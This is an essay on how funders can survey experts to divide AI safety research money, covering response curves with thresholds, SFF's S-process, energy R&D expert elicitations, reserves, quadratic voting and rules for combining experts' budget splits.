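Imagine a foundation choosing between two research areas. Area A is detecting hidden capabilities, and the foundation measures progress there by the share of deliberately concealed skills that auditors find in a model. Area B is monitoring AI agents, and the measure is the share of staged sabotage attempts that a monitor catches. The foundation values a gain of one percentage point equally in both areas. An expert forecasts the following gains, compared with no new money.

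| New money | A: detecting hidden capabilities | B: monitoring AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 12 points | 2 points |
| $10 million | 18 points | 22 points |
| $15 million | 20 points | 26 points |

In area A, each further $5 million adds less than the one before. Area B has a *threshold*, a sum below which money achieves little. Its researchers would spend the first $5 million building a realistic environment for testing monitors, and would need another $5 million to improve the monitors.

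If the foundation has $10 million and spends it $5 million at a time, each time on whichever of A and B would gain more points, it chooses A first, for 12 points rather than 2, and then A again, for 6 rather than 2. That gains 18 points in total, compared with 22 from spending everything on B and 14 from an equal split.

The mistake is much larger with $15 million. After two purchases in A, a third purchase in either area adds 2 points, bringing the total to 20. Giving A $5 million and B $10 million would gain 34 points.

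Buying the best next step works when returns diminish in every area, as in Daniel's logarithmic model, because a poor purchase never has to come before a better one in the same area. In that model, a larger budget also never reduces any area's grant. In this example, however, the best plan gives A $5 million when the budget is $5 million, nothing when it is $10 million, and $5 million again when it is $15 million.

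To find the best plan, the foundation has to compare whole plans. If vᵢ is the value of a point in area i and gᵢ(xᵢ) is the forecast gain from giving it xᵢ, the foundation chooses the amounts that make this sum as large as possible:

sum of vᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ), where the xᵢ add up to no more than the budget

With two areas, anyone can check every plan by hand. With 20 areas and four possible amounts for each, including zero, there are about a trillion plans. A computer can avoid most of that work by adding one area at a time and keeping only the best plan for each total:

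best(k, t) = the largest value, over all x, of vₖ gₖ(x) + best(k − 1, t − x)

Here best(k, t) is the most value that t dollars can buy from the first k areas. For a budget of $100 million in steps of $5 million, the calculation takes fewer than 1,700 comparisons.

The funder's values can also change the answer. If a point in A were worth 25% more than a point in B, the foundation should put its $10 million in A after all. The plan for $15 million is much more robust. It remains the best unless a point in A is worth less than a third of a point in B or more than 2.75 points in B. A funder unsure of its values should run this check before committing any money.

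O'Brien and colleagues' tractability question asked only about $10 million, the middle row of the table. An expert who answered from that row would be slightly more positive about B. A funder with $5 million who followed her advice would gain 2 points instead of 12. A low rating, as with access control, is just as hard to interpret, because only a forecast for a larger sum can show whether the area is just short of a threshold.

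### What energy experts forecast

Governments that fund energy research face a similar choice, and researchers have run more than 20 surveys to help them. The US National Research Council recommended that the Department of Energy use such surveys when it allocates its research money.

*Expert Views — and Disagreements — About the Potential of Energy Technology R&D*, by Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues, combined three large survey projects from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard and the Italian research institute FEEM. The surveys covered nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture, and electricity and fuels made from plants. Experts forecast how public spending on research and development (R&D) would affect the cost of each technology by 2030. For most of the technologies, *Expert Views* reports a median cost reduction of around 20% at the budgets considered. Solar power and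 carbon capture showed some promise, but experts disagreed about them.

A government can't divide its budget using these percentages alone. Making a technology 20% cheaper is worth far more if it will supply a third of the country's electricity than if it will supply 1%. Diaz Anadon and colleagues therefore tell policymakers to combine the forecasts with an economic analysis.

*Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (2016) carried out that second step, using American surveys from 2009 to 2011 on six kinds of technology. Energy storage and solar panels offered the greatest returns, and the government's existing allocation was very different from the model's best allocations. According to the analysis, the benefits to consumers and producers could also justify a budget ten times that of 2012, a result that could not have come from asking experts to divide a fixed total.

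The tenfold figure is less reliable than the finding that the existing allocation was poor. The estimated benefits were very uncertain, and the uncertainty grew with spending. Few experts have seen what happens when a government multiplies a research budget by ten, so at that level they are mostly extrapolating.

*Too Early to Pick Winners* (Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the study that combined the three projects, concludes that governments should diversify because experts disagree. Disagreement alone isn't a sufficient reason. If half the experts expect research to cut the cost of solar power by 40% and the other half expect no effect, the average forecast is a 20% cut. Solar research is then still a better choice than research on another technology for which everyone forecasts a 15% cut, if the two are otherwise equally valuable. The case for diversifying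 is stronger if the government can fund both technologies for, say, three years, see which experts were right about solar power, and then move the money.

The energy researchers also had trouble comparing their surveys, which used different measures, assumptions and dates. Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2015) had to standardise the results of thirteen surveys before combining them in *Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) compared three surveys, partly because researchers knew little about how a survey's design affects its forecasts. A table from the study, *Descriptive statistics* (2013), shows that some of the cost estimates assumed a "recommended" research budget and others a "high" one. AI safety researchers could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on the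 outcome, the date and the exact sums before the first survey.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses curves to distribute money for AI safety, mostly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. Tallinn developed the method with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. They named it the "S-process" because it relies on an app that simulates grant decisions (*SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*).

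The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) appoints recommenders, who read the applications and draw a curve for each one showing the marginal value of money at each level of funding. An algorithm then simulates the recommenders taking turns to distribute money, each giving it to the application with the highest marginal value on her own curves. In one earlier round, each turn moved $1,000. Next, the recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, revise their curves and run the simulation again. Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders to determine how much money each one directs, and the funders can change the final amounts.

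Twelve recommenders took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 S-Process, which recommended $34.33 million in grants (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The fund says a round takes six to eight months, and it planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

Once the recommenders have drawn their curves, the fund can apply them to a different budget without asking anyone again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did this in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), simulating an extra $5 million and an extra $10 million to show other donors where more money could go. The training programme MATS would get $220,000 of the extra $5 million, or $440,000 of the extra $10 million. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would get none of the extra $5 million, but $120,000 of the extra $10 million.

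However, the process handles thresholds badly. An earlier version of the app built each curve from the value of the first dollar, the last dollar that would be useful, and how the curve bent in between, and it only allowed marginal value to fall. A recommender who believed the forecasts for area B would have had to smooth them, perhaps by giving each of the first two $5 million steps a value of 11. An algorithm allocating $10 million in $5 million steps would give the first step to A, where it is worth 12, and the second to B, because 11 is more than the 6 that a second step in A is worth. The real gain would be 14 points, the worst result that $10 million could buy. Letting recommenders draw rising curves wouldn't solve the problem either, because an algorithm that always buys the best next step would never buy B's first $5 million, which achieves little, and so would never reach the more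 valuable second step.

The shape of the curve also rewards applicants who ask for more. By default, the earlier app drew marginal value as a straight line from the first dollar's value down to zero at the last useful dollar. Suppose two projects have equally valuable first dollars, but one could use $200,000 and the other $400,000. If the money runs out when marginal value has fallen by half, the first gets $100,000 and the second $200,000. A team that needs $200,000 therefore has an incentive to persuade the recommenders that it could use $400,000.

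In 2024, each further grant the fund published had to be at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what the organisation had requested. This rule excludes trivial sums, but a project that needs a whole laboratory could get 10% of its request and still be unable to start. The recommenders' discussions and the funder's final adjustments are better protection, if somebody notices the problem.

When recommenders disagree, the process generally favours projects that at least one of them is excited about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that its list doesn't represent the group's average opinion. In 2025, recommenders in one of its three tracks assigned $1,561,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while those in another assigned it $46,000 and those in the third assigned it nothing. The other recommenders may still have thought well of it, because an organisation's next dollar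 is worth less once somebody else has funded it. Recommenders can publicly object to a grant but can't veto it. The company Ovelle Bio was recommended for $667,000 even though at least two of them objected.

That year, the fund also added a simulated recommender that used the equally weighted average of everyone's curves. The fund allocated $3.58 million this way, about a tenth of the total. Favouring enthusiastic recommenders makes sense for research in which one success can make up for many failures. It is riskier when a project could do harm, because the most optimistic recommender may be the one who has overlooked the danger.

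Nobody can later check the numbers the S-process produces, because a recommender's curve combines a forecast of what a project will achieve with a judgement of how much that is worth. If she values one project's first dollar at 9 and another's at 6, no later event can prove her wrong. Anyone can check the energy experts' forecasts in 2030 by looking up what solar power costs.

### What could be scored in AI safety?

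AI safety has no obvious measure comparable to the price of solar power. Counting disasters would take too long, and their absence could have many causes. A survey would need to ask about outcomes that an independent team could measure in two or three years. The table gives some possibilities.

| Area | Outcome to forecast | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden capabilities | Share of deliberately concealed skills that auditors find | Skills that a model conceals in a way nobody tested |
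| Monitoring AI agents | Share of staged sabotage attempts caught, at a fixed rate of false alarms | Kinds of sabotage that nobody thought to stage |
| Confidential computing | How much it costs a hired team to steal a test model's weights | Attackers with inside help |
| Theory of deep learning | How accurately a theory predicts the behaviour of models trained later | Insights that are useful in other ways |

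The outcomes at the top of the table are much easier to score than those at the bottom, so a foundation that only funded areas with good measures would come to favour testing over theory. The word "measurable" in O'Brien and colleagues' tractability statement may already have had a similar effect. Researchers could also learn to do well on the test without making models safer, so an outside team should keep the concealed skills and staged attacks secret until the scoring date.

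The survey must also specify which models the outcome refers to. Auditors might find 60% of the concealed skills in today's models but only 20% in 2028 models, even if their methods have improved. If one expert imagines today's models and another imagines future ones, their forecasts can't be compared. A clear definition might be "the most capable model available to the public on 1 January 2028".

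Even with perfect measures, the funder still has to decide how much 10 more points in detecting hidden skills is worth compared with 10 more points in catching sabotage. This may be harder than forecasting. Experts could help by answering a separate question about importance, such as how much harm auditors would prevent by finding every hidden skill. The funder could then separate the forecasts it can check from the judgements it has to take on trust.

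### Scoring a forecast after the money is spent

Experts should forecast a range as well as a single number. Suppose each expert gives a range that she is 90% sure will contain the result. One common rule adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and a lower score is better. If auditors find 65% of the concealed skills, an expert who predicted 40% to 60% scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, while one who predicted 30% to 70% scores 40. An expert gets the best average score by giving the range she really believes, so the rule discourages both false confidence and excessive caution.

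However, a foundation can observe only one point on each curve. If it gives area A $10 million, it will never learn what $5 million would have achieved. It also won't learn what would have happened without the grant, which it needs to know to measure the gain. Suppose an expert predicts that auditors will find 30% of the concealed skills with no new money and 48% with $10 million. The foundation gives the $10 million, and the auditors find 48%. Her forecast looks correct, but if AI companies would have developed the same methods anyway, the grant achieved nothing.

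A foundation could help test these forecasts by holding a lottery among applications it found equally good, then comparing the winners with the losers. This is practical for small grants, but not for a single $15 million programme. Experts who forecast the results of many small grants well would deserve some trust when forecasting large ones, though probably not when forecasting thresholds, because small projects provide little evidence about what happens above them.

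Some evidence suggests that people who evaluate AI safety grants are overconfident. In Sempere's grant experiment, the researchers each gave two ranges for every grant and were 90% sure that each range contained the answer. If that confidence had been justified, both ranges would have contained the answer at least 80% of the time. Two ranges that contain the same answer must overlap, so at most about 9 of the 45 pairs should have failed to overlap, but 19 did.

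Overconfidence is especially costly near a threshold. The expert in the first example expects B to gain 22 points with $10 million. Suppose she admits that B might need more than that, in which case it would gain only 2. If p is her probability that $10 million is enough, the gain she should expect is:

22p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 20p

This is more than the 18 points A offers only if p is above 0.8. If she is 70% sure but writes down 22, the foundation will choose the wrong area. A survey should therefore ask directly how likely each sum is to be enough to pass the threshold.

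Scoring also does little to restrain an expert who wants the money herself. She can forecast 40 points, receive the grant this year and get a bad score in 2028. A bad score deters her more if she expects to advise the same foundation again and knows it will look at her record. In at least one earlier round of the S-process, recommenders couldn't fund organisations where they had a conflict of interest. A forecasting survey could apply a similar rule by leaving an expert's forecasts about her own field out of the calculation, while still publishing them for comparison.

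Forecasting takes far more effort than rating. An expert forecasting 20 areas at four funding levels (no new money and three larger sums), with a best guess, a low figure and a high figure for each, would have to provide 240 numbers. Few busy researchers would do that carefully. A shortlist of five areas reduces the total to 60, and an expert who knows only two of them needs to provide 24.

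## Which formats avoid forced zero-sum answers?

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) surveyed the people due to attend. They published the answers of 59 attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. In one question, they asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average score was +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, and −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power.

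One commenter guessed that the AI safety leaders surveyed had read the question in two ways, so their answers may not show that they want to cut work on misaligned AI. Some may have wanted everything to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed total and so had to give something a negative score. Ruth has the same difficulty with interpretability, which she thinks deserves more if new money arrives and less if it doesn't. Suppose all 59 respondents felt that way about misaligned AI. If 25 imagined new money and answered "more", 33 imagined a fixed total and answered "less", and one answered "the same", the average would be −0.14 even though nobody disagreed about the risk.

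Some of the disagreement was probably about the risk itself. The survey also asked when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Respondents who gave this an even chance of happening by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. There is no obvious reason why the second group would be more likely to assume a fixed total.

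Other respondents gave reasons for their answers that are lost in an average. One thought all the issues deserved much more support, and so answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected. This person could give an issue a low score and still want it to get more funding. Another wanted the community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, so a low score from them was partly about who should pay.

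The survey also asked which of 14 sub-fields it was most important to give significantly more resources, and let people pick up to three. Technical AI safety research came tenth, picked by 15% of 58 respondents, or about nine people. This doesn't show that the others wanted to cut it, because someone who would double its funding but thinks three other fields need money more urgently would leave it unpicked, as would someone who would abolish it. The three-pick limit also meant that most sub-fields were bound to get a low percentage. If everyone had used all three picks and spread them evenly, each sub-field would have got 21%.

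### Three constraints

An expert who divides a fixed budget has to spend the whole sum. If she thinks the listed areas could make good use of only $10 million of a $30 million budget, she still has to divide the other $20 million among them.

An expert dividing a fixed budget also has to lower one listed area to raise another, which makes her answer zero-sum. A survey can impose this trade-off without requiring experts to use their whole allotment. At the summit, respondents could pick fewer than three sub-fields, but anyone who had picked three could add another only by dropping one.

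The third constraint is a real scarcity of money or people, which no question can remove. Many of the summit's attendees thought a shortage of talent was holding AI safety back more than a shortage of money. If they are right, a researcher who joins a monitoring project may leave a gap in another area even when the foundation has plenty of money, so a question about "resources" should specify money or people.

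A fixed total doesn't necessarily make people think about real scarcity. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a survey about the switch to cleaner heating. Participants first divided 45 points among nine statements about values such as saving money, equality and freedom of choice. They then chose between ways of organising the switch. People who had given the most points to low costs for users still generally chose individual solutions, which were more expensive. The researchers said the points task showed people's values under no constraints, which is a reasonable description despite the fixed total, because nothing in the task had a price.

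The table shows how eight formats handle the three constraints.

| Format | Must she use the whole total? | Must she mark down one area to raise another? | Where does real scarcity come in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ratings | There is no total | No | The funder deals with it afterwards |
| More-or-less scale | There is no total | Only if she assumes that funding is fixed | Unclear, unless the question says where the money comes from |
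| Fixed split | Yes | Yes | In the trade-offs among listed areas |
| Split with a reserve | No | Only when the reserve is empty | In the stated use of the reserve |
| Choice with an opt-out | No | She can pick only one option, but may reject them all | In what happens if she picks none |
| Anchored best-worst task | No | Yes for the order, no for whether each area deserves money | In the named alternative |
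| Quadratic voting | Not if she may keep credits | Only when she runs out of credits | In the credits, which stand in for money |
| Response curves | No | No | In the budget that the funder applies later |

Ratings and response curves are the only formats that never force an expert to lower one area to raise another. Ratings avoid this by leaving cost out of the answer, and response curves avoid it by asking experts for forecasts and letting the funder divide the budget. With a reserve or quadratic voting, experts are still under some pressure to choose between areas, but less until the money or credits run out.

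### Keeping some money back

A *reserve* is money that the respondent may leave unassigned and that then goes to a stated use. Suppose Daniel can put any part of his $30 million in reserve, and he thinks the reserve does 0.15 units of good per million dollars. He should fund each area until the next dollar there would do no more good than a dollar in reserve. His earlier formula still applies, with r = 0.15 in place of λ:

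xᵢ = max(0, aᵢ/r − cᵢ)

If these amounts total more than $30 million, the reserve is empty and he has to make an ordinary split. The table shows his answers in millions of dollars, with $0 for interpretability in every row.

| Daniel's opinion | Fixed split: monitoring, confidential computing | With a reserve: monitoring, confidential computing | Left in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values (4 and 3) | 14.3, 15.7 | 6.7, 10.0 | 13.3 |
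| Confidential computing is worth 4 | 10.0, 20.0 | 6.7, 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Confidential computing is worth 6 | 4.0, 26.0 | 4.0, 26.0 | 0 |
| All areas are worth a fifth less than he thought | 14.3, 15.7 | 1.3, 6.0 | 22.7 |

A reserve prevents zero-sum answers only until it runs out. When Daniel raises his opinion of confidential computing from 3 to 4, a fixed split makes him take $4.3 million from monitoring, even though his opinion of monitoring has not fallen. With a reserve, the extra money comes out of the reserve and monitoring keeps its $6.7 million. If he raises his opinion of confidential computing to 6, however, the reserve runs out and monitoring loses money.

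In the last row, Daniel's lower opinion of the whole field leaves his fixed split unchanged but adds $9.4 million to the reserve.

The amount he leaves in the reserve also depends on how much good he thinks it will do. If he expected only 0.10 units of good per million dollars, he would leave nothing. The survey therefore has to specify where the money goes, as it does with an opt-out.

### Choosing public projects in the Netherlands

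Dutch researchers have tried a similar format with thousands of people. In *participatory value evaluation*, respondents see a list of public projects with their costs and effects, and choose a set that fits within the government's budget. They can't fund part of a project. In the fixed-budget version, the government keeps unspent money for later projects. In the flexible-budget version, respondents can also raise or lower the budget by changing taxes.

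*An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2019) reports the first use of the method, a study of flood protection with 2,900 participants and a budget of €700 million. For each of four places along the river Waal, participants chose between strengthening the dikes and a more expensive plan that also gave the river room to flood safely. They could spend the rest of the budget on six other projects, including two roads, or leave it for the next year.

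Because people could save the money, Mouter and colleagues could estimate whether each project was worth its cost as well as how it compared with the others. At one of the four places, they estimated an 86% probability that the more expensive plan was better for society than choosing the cheaper one and saving the difference. They estimated only a 31% probability that widening the A2 motorway was better than saving the money, and concluded that the government shouldn't do it whatever the budget. If people had been required to spend everything, the motorway could have come last, but that wouldn't have shown whether it was a bad project or just the least good of several worthwhile ones. These probabilities come from a model of what citizens prefer, so they are not forecasts of how well the projects would work.

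*A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation* (Dekker, Koster and Mouter, 2024) gives more detail about unspent money in a second study. The transport authority in Amsterdam offered 16 projects that would cost about €386.5 million together, and respondents had €100 million to spend. The projects ranged from a pedestrian tunnel for about €3 million to a bus connection for about €50 million. The analysis covers 2,227 people, each of whom chose one set of projects.

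Suppose a respondent in the fixed version has €8 million left, enough for the tunnel, but hasn't chosen it. She evidently prefers to save the money. The researchers learn less from her not choosing the bus connection, because she couldn't have paid for it without dropping another project. She may think it's a waste of money, or just worse value than the projects she picked. Dekker and colleagues therefore treat affordable and unaffordable projects differently in their model. A funder reading a list of rejected grants should make the same distinction.

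Only 20.8% of respondents in the fixed version spent the entire budget, compared with 42.4% in the flexible version. Over half of those in the fixed version had between €1 million and €10 million left, often too little for another project they wanted. Of the 1,184 people who could change the budget, 381 did so, and 346 of those had nothing left over, so most seem to have adjusted the total to fit their preferred projects. When people choose whole projects, small leftovers are therefore weak evidence that they wanted to save. An AI safety survey can avoid this problem by letting experts assign any sum to an area, as long as each area can use small amounts.

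Letting people change the total budget had little effect on which projects they chose. The two versions ran at different times, so the evidence isn't perfect, but it suggests that a survey can ask about the size of the budget without greatly changing how people compare projects.

### Paying more for each extra vote

*Quadratic voting* predicted donations better than ratings did. Each expert has a fixed budget of credits, and v votes for or against an item cost v² credits. An expert with 100 credits could spend them all on eight votes for monitoring (64 credits) and six for confidential computing (36 credits). A ninth vote for monitoring would cost another 17 credits, so she would have to reduce confidential computing from six votes to four.

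The rising price encourages people to spread their votes according to how strongly they feel. Suppose an expert thinks each vote for area i is worth uᵢ. She wants to make this sum as large as possible:

sum of uᵢvᵢ, where the vᵢ² add up to no more than 100

The marginal cost of a vote is 2vᵢ credits, so an extra credit gives her uᵢ/(2vᵢ) in value. She gains by moving credits to areas where this ratio is higher, so at the best allocation it is the same for every area, and her votes are proportional to the uᵢ. If a vote for monitoring is worth 4 to her and a vote for confidential computing is worth 3, she buys eight votes for monitoring and six for confidential computing. If every vote cost one credit instead, she would get the most value by spending all 100 credits on monitoring.

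As with a fixed split, an expert who uses all her credits reveals only relative opinions. Her votes also aren't sums of money, so eight votes for monitoring show strong support but not whether it needs $2 million or $20 million.

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, tested quadratic voting on American voters. More than a thousand of them first rated ten policy proposals on a seven-point scale and then voted on the same proposals with 100 credits. The researchers counted an answer as strong if it was at either end of the rating scale or used at least three votes. When rating, 13.1% of people gave strong answers to eight or more proposals, compared with 7.2% when using quadratic voting.

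The budget didn't force this change, because three votes on each of the ten proposals would have used only 90 credits. Respondents could have expressed strong views on every proposal, but many saved credits for the ones they cared about most. Quarfoot and colleagues see this as an improvement, but some respondents complained that the limit kept them from expressing their true feelings. An expert who sincerely thinks that eight areas are vital might make the same complaint.

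Leftover credits are hard to interpret, and they don't mean that an expert thinks the field has enough money. In the calculation above, credits have no other use, so an expert who cares at all about any area should spend as many as she can. If she has three left, she may have too few for another whole vote, and if she has forty left, she may be indifferent to the remaining areas or tired of the survey.

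Some people may also spend credits just to get rid of them. Quarfoot and colleagues noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a proposal, and suspected that respondents with spare credits had bought single votes on issues about which they were neutral. They suggested selling fractions of a vote, or letting people get a refund or bank their credits. Banking would make leftover credits more meaningful, because an AI safety expert who saved forty for next year's survey would be showing that she expected better uses for them later.

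Experts would also need a larger budget than the voters had. Cavaillé and colleagues, who likewise let people keep unspent credits, warn that respondents with too few credits may choose at random which issues to give fewer votes. With 20 research categories, two votes for each would use 80 of 100 credits, and three for each would require 180.

Quadratic voting also takes more effort. In the test by Quarfoot and colleagues, people revised their votes on about 35% of the proposals, compared with 8% when rating. The revisions may reflect careful thought, but people liked quadratic voting slightly less, scoring it 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5 for rating. Cavaillé and colleagues found that 6% of respondents dropped out of quadratic voting, compared with 1% for ratings. In a panel of 50 experts, that difference would mean losing two or three more people.

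Most of this evidence comes from the general public. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* (Bassetti, Chen and Dias) reports a pilot of the format with municipal decision-makers, who are closer to a funder's advisers, but the pilot offers only descriptive evidence.

### Evasion and inflation

A reserve lets an expert avoid difficult comparisons. If she doesn't want to choose between two colleagues' fields, she can leave the money unassigned and say she is being cautious.

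The Amsterdam study suggests that most people don't do this. In the fixed version, at most 24% of respondents left more than €10 million of their €100 million unspent. But people who found the choice too hard could instead delegate it to an expert. Of the 2,512 people who finished that survey, 270 did so, and the analysis excludes them. In the flood study, about 20% delegated, even though the survey company paid them less if they did. This option is worth copying because an expert who can answer "I don't know enough to compare these" has less reason to use the reserve to hide her ignorance.

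The starting allocation also affects how much money stays in reserve. If all the money starts there, an expert who gives up halfway leaves a large sum unspent. If the survey starts with an equal split, the same expert spends the whole budget without having thought about it. Researchers could start half the panel each way and compare the amounts left in reserve.

Self-interest probably makes experts leave too little in the reserve rather than too much. If the reserve goes to malaria nets, an expert and her colleagues can't receive any of the money she leaves there. So a large reserve is evidence that the field can't use more money, and an empty reserve is weaker evidence that it can. The flood study is slightly reassuring about self-interest, because people recruited from the area around the river chose much the same projects as the whole sample, but living near a river is different from having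 a salary that depends on the result.

Formats without any limit, such as ratings, invite exaggeration instead. Respondents in the flexible version of the flood study could raise the budget, but on average they chose €688 million, slightly less than the €700 million they started with. They were taxpayers, though, so a larger budget meant higher taxes for them, while AI safety experts would pay nothing if they raised a foundation's budget.

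Participants in *What Can Interactive Visualization do for Participatory Budgeting in Chicago?* (2024) disagreed about how freely voters should be able to allocate money. Two pointed out that voters could give a project less than its proposed cost to ask for a cheaper version, or more to ask for a bigger one. Three others worried that letting people allocate money without a limit would give them false expectations about how a city can spend it.

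A survey can ask how large a budget should be separately from how to divide it. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) describes the 2020 budget survey by the city of Austin, Texas, which had one part about revenue and another that was deliberately zero-sum. In the zero-sum part, residents moved existing money among 11 services, including the police, in steps of $250,000. A survey of AI safety experts could likewise ask how large the total should be in one question and how they would divide a stated sum in another, provided that the first question specifies who would lose the money.

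### Wording the questions

Instead of one more-or-less question, the summit's organisers could have asked two:

> Suppose total funding for work on these risks stays the same for the next two years. Should each risk get much less of it than now, less, the same, more or much more?

> Now suppose total funding grows by half, with new money that would otherwise have gone to other causes. Compared with now, should each risk get much less, less, the same, more or much more?

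An attendee who wanted everything to grow could say so in answer to the second question, and her answer to the first would still show what she would cut if there were no new money. If she answered "more" to everything in the first question, the software could remind her that the total is fixed.

For a split with a reserve, a foundation could write:

> The foundation has $30 million of new money that it could spend on AI safety research in 2027 and 2028. It will not cut any existing grant. The table shows roughly what each area now receives from all funders. How much of the $30 million, if any, should each area get? You may leave any amount in reserve, which the foundation will spend on malaria nets during the same two years.

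Naming the same two years prevents experts from using the reserve to wait for better proposals. If the foundation would save the money for later AI safety grants, it should say that instead, because the amount experts reserve will then reflect whether they expect better projects later.

The next question should ask about the reason for the reserve:

> You left $12 million in reserve. What was your main reason?
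> - The listed areas could not use the money well.
> - They could use it well, but malaria nets would do more good.
> - The best use for it is missing from the list.
> - I could not compare the areas.

The first two answers are judgements about the value of the research. The third indicates a fault in the list, and the fourth indicates that the expert should have had the chance to decline, so it would be a mistake to count all four as votes for a smaller field.

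Experts who leave nothing need a way to ask for more:

> Suppose the foundation could move another $20 million to these areas from its malaria programme. Should it? If so, which areas should get the money?

This question makes it harder to ask for a larger total without thinking about what it would cost. An expert who cares only about her own field can still ask for more, but the foundation will at least see that she prefers her field to the malaria programme.

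Researchers should test these wordings before a foundation relies on them. They could give half of a pilot group the reserve and the other half a fixed split, then add each area's present funding to its new money and compare the totals. If Daniel's model is right, the reserve should change the amounts but not the ratios between the totals of areas that get new money. His totals for monitoring and confidential computing had a ratio of 4 to 3 in the fixed split, and they would keep that ratio with the reserve, at $26.7 million and $20 million. If the two halves gave very different ratios, the reserve would be changing how experts compare the areas as well as how much they want to spend.

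## How should the answers of many experts be combined?

A funder usually wants a single set of answers from a panel, so whoever analyses the survey has to choose a rule for combining the experts' answers. Two reasonable rules can rank the same research areas differently.

### Multiplying before or after averaging

Suppose one expert gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each question and then multiplied. Both averages here are 3, so the promise score would be 9. If the analyst multiplies each expert's own ratings first, both experts get 5, and so does the area. The two rules are related in this way:

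mean of products = product of means + covariance of importance and tractability

The covariance is negative when the experts who rate an area as more important also rate it as less tractable. Here it is −4. Nobody can calculate it from the published survey results, which give the average for each question but not each expert's pair of answers.

The better rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them is right about both questions and nobody knows which, the area is worth 5 whichever expert is right. If both made random errors on both questions, averaging first cancels some of the errors, and 9 is the better estimate. They may also have pictured different projects, one vital but hopeless and the other easy but trivial. Then 9 would be the score of a project that neither had in mind. An analyst with the individual answers should calculate both scores and treat an area as unsettled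 if its rank depends on the choice.

### Correcting for generous raters

To correct for generous and strict raters, an analyst can subtract each expert's average from her ratings. Ratings of 5, 5 and 4 become +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67. Each expert's corrected ratings add up to zero, so they show only her relative opinions, like the shares in a budget split.

The correction does more damage when experts rate different areas, as they did in the O'Brien survey. Suppose an evaluation researcher gives her three areas 5, 5 and 4, and a deep learning theorist gives hers 2, 2 and 3. After the correction, the theorist's best area scores +0.67, the highest of all six. The correction removes the difference between the two fields along with any difference in how generously the two experts rate.

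A survey can reduce this problem by having everyone also rate the same few well-known areas. If an expert rates those areas half a point above the panel's average, the analyst can subtract half a point from all her ratings. This assumes that she is no more generous to her own field than to the shared areas.

It is also hard to tell whether experts score generously or think more highly of the ideas. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, analysed a survey in which 91 experts judged 205 ideas for research on newborn health. On a scale from 0 to 100, experts based in low- and middle-income countries gave a median score of 72, compared with 57 from those in high-income countries. The gap was only 7 points on whether researchers could answer the question ethically, but 24 points on whether the results could help the most vulnerable groups.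 A general habit of scoring high would probably have produced more similar gaps. Experts in low- and middle-income countries may have known more about conditions in poorer countries, and in that case subtracting their average score would remove that knowledge from the results.

### Why an average rewards exaggeration

The obvious way to combine budget splits is to average the points given to each area, since the averages always add up to 100. Suppose five experts divide 100 points between evaluations and theory. Four want to give evaluations 30 points and the fifth wants to give them 60. If everyone answers honestly, the mean for evaluations is 36. If the fifth expert answers 100 instead, the mean rises to 44, which is closer to what she wants. The other four can bring it back down to 30 by lowering their answers to 12.5. No expert can then gain by changing her answer, but all five answers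 differ from what the experts think.

The median doesn't reward this. It is 30 when everyone is honest and stays at 30 if the fifth expert answers 100, because her honest answer was already above 30.

With three or more areas, however, the medians may not add up to 100. If three experts answer (60, 20, 20), (20, 60, 20) and (20, 20, 60), the median for every area is 20, so the total is 60. Rescaling the medians to 100 fixes the total but can reward dishonesty again. Suppose an expert wants (40, 20, 40) and the others answer (20, 70, 10) and (60, 30, 10). If she is honest, the rescaled medians are (50, 37.5, 12.5). If she answers (30, 20, 50), they become about (42.9, 42.9, 14.3), which is closer overall to what she wants.

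*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem by adding invented answers, called phantoms. With three experts, each area gets four phantoms. The phantoms start at 0 and rise until the areas' medians, counting both real and invented answers, add up to 100. In one version, called *independent markets*, the phantoms stay equally spaced as they rise.

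Suppose the three experts answer (0, 50, 50), (50, 50, 0) and (90, 0, 10). When the phantoms reach 0, 20, 40 and 60, the numbers for the first area are 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, so its median is 40. The medians for the other two areas are 40 and 20, so the three medians add up to 100. The table compares this result with those of other rules. The least-distance rule chooses the split whose differences from the experts' answers, in points, have the smallest sum. Ties go to the most even split.

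| Rule | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 46.7 | 33.3 | 20 |
| Rescaled median | 45.5 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| Least distance | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Independent markets | 40 | 40 | 20 |

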